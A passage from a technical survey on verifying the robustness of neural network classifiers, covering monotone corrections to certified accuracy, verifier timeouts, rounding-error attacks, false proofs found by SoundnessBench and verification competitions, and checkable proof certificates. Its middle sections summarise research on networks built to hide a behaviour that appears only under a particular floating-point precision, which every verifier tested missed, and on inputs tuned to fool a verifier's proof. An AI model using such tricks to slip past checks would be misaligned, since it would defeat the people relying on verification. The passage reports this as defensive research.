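Researchers can correct for this by counting an input as certified at a radius if the certifier succeeded at that radius or any larger one. Here the runs at 0.85 raise every figure to 100%. The corrected curve never rises with the radius, and computing it takes no extra runs if researchers have already tested the larger radii. The correction requires only that the certifier is sound and that each larger region contains the smaller ones, so all the runs must use the same norm, centre and pixel limits. It also helps with complete verifiers that have a time limit, since a search can time out at one radius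 and finish at a larger one.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) applies the same idea to a radius that measures how far a dataset may differ from the original. It reuses bounds from a large radius at smaller ones and keeps the best valid bound at each. Its proof does not assume that separately computed certificates are monotone.

A paper that makes this correction should state the radius at which each proof succeeded, so that readers can reproduce it.

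Papers commonly give a separate figure for each radius, as Singh and colleagues did in 2019. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies robustness when an attacker can change a few pixels completely, verified 99.8% of the instances with three changed pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. Falling totals like these don't show that every input behaves monotonically, because a total rises only if more inputs regain a proof at the larger radius than lose one.

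Even at one radius, certified accuracy may not show which network is more robust. Ladner and colleagues list how often α,β-CROWN timed out on each of the six networks trained with MTL-IBP mentioned earlier. An image on which the verifier timed out may or may not be robust, so a network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified share and its certified share plus its timed-out share.

| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Certified | Timed out | Range for robust accuracy |
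|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$ on CIFAR-10, the wide network has much lower certified accuracy but could still be the more robust of the two.

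### Rounding errors and deployed networks

Non-monotone bounds can only make a certified figure too low, but rounding errors and bugs can produce a false proof and so make it too high.

Rounding matters most when the certified lower bound is barely positive. Bisection often ends at a radius where the bound is this small, because it keeps enlarging the ball until the proof fails.

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a mixed-integer solver, using inputs that it only just proves robust. They kept the network and $\varepsilon$ fixed and changed the brightness of an image until MIPVerify barely proved it robust. They then used the verifier to find the image in the ball that came closest to changing the class, and made random changes to its pixels, on the scale of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, until the network's actual implementation misclassified it. They found such images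 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for several implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs. They also made CROWN produce wrong results, but they had to design the network themselves to do so.

A safety margin protects against small rounding errors. Uddin and colleagues estimate that rounding changes their networks' outputs by about $10^{-13}$. They repeated the proofs for their smallest model, requiring the property to hold by at least $10^{-9}$, and required a margin of $10^{-6}$ for a small transformer. A proof with such a margin also covers the program that runs the network. Adding a margin usually makes the reported certified radius slightly smaller.

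DeepPoly's outward rounding ensures that the bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network can produce a different output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how the order of operations matters. In double precision with rounding down, evaluating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Precision also matters, since evaluating $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

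An attacker can use differences in floating-point arithmetic to make a network behave differently depending on where it runs. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but switch to a hidden behaviour under a particular precision or order of operations. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network computes a different function. Xie and Alanwar recheck most of their certificates with outward rounding, but say that the certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic and not to a version running in single precision.

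An attacker must tamper with the weights to hide behaviour in a network, so this attack matters most when an organisation verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. The attack on MIPVerify requires only control over the input, but it works only where the verified margin is close to zero. Both papers suggest using networks with integers or fixed-point numbers to avoid or control rounding errors.

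### Bugs and wrong results

A verifier based on a correct algorithm can still report false proofs if its implementation has a bug. These are hard to notice because usually nobody knows the right answer to a difficult instance. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark based on vision transformers. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

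In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created test cases with known answers. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen points by a tiny margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, so any proof of robustness on those instances is false.

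The version of α,β-CROWN from the 2024 competition gave 10 false proofs when it split neurons, and so did NeuralSAT. All of these were on networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both tools used a library that assumed the averaging windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds when they did. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on a tanh network and two vision transformers, and its developers suspected the connection to an external solver. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could analyse the transformers. No tool showed errors on the networks with only ReLU, convolutional and fully connected layers.

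The competition adopted this kind of test. Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench instance in the 2025 edition had a counterexample. The 2026 edition also included a benchmark that encodes 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one. The table lists the tools that gave incorrect results in the 2026 main track.

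| Tool | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

Agate was an early version of a new tool. The other five entrants, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no incorrect results. The counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, which inflates them as a measure of false proofs. They may also leave out some false proofs, because on most benchmarks the organisers can recognise one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

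The 2026 edition also changed the rules for valid counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, if one tool proved the property and another found a counterexample just outside the region. The new rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output meets the conditions only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. The organisers calculate outputs with one fixed version of a standard program. Its results also contain rounding errors, so borderline cases still depend on that choice.

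### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists needs more evidence. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way for a verifier to record a proof as it works. The proof is a tree of the cases into which the verifier split the problem. Each leaf lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints for that case into a contradiction. For example, adding $x \le 1$ and $-x \le -2$ gives $0 \le -1$, so no $x$ satisfies both.

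A checker only has to walk through the proof tree and add up constraints, which is much simpler than finding the proof. If rounding errors led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning. But the proofs can be very long. A method that always produced short ones would show that NP equals coNP, settling a major open problem in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making them smaller.

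The checker also has to be correct. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could contain the same kinds of error as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reimplemented it in a system that can prove programs correct, and found that the new version was more reliable but less scalable. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores its certificates as exact fractions, so the check involves no rounding.

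Other projects verify the certifier instead of each result. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automatically checks mathematical rules, written in a special language, for certifiers such as DeepZ. This can catch a wrong formula for a ReLU or a pooling layer, but not a bug in a separate program that implements the formula. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that a working program is correct. Its certifier is simpler than DeepPoly and relies on a global limit on how fast the network's outputs can change.

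*TorchLean* (2026) uses a single definition of a network both to run it and to prove things about it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. It checks certificates from outside tools before accepting them, but the fast external numerical code it interfaces with remains unverified.

Linear bounds are well suited to such checks. A certificate for a DeepPoly run needs to contain the input region, the pre-activation bounds and the slopes. A checker can then repeat the back-substitutions in exact arithmetic without knowing how the certifier chose the slopes. The 2026 competition did not require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal.
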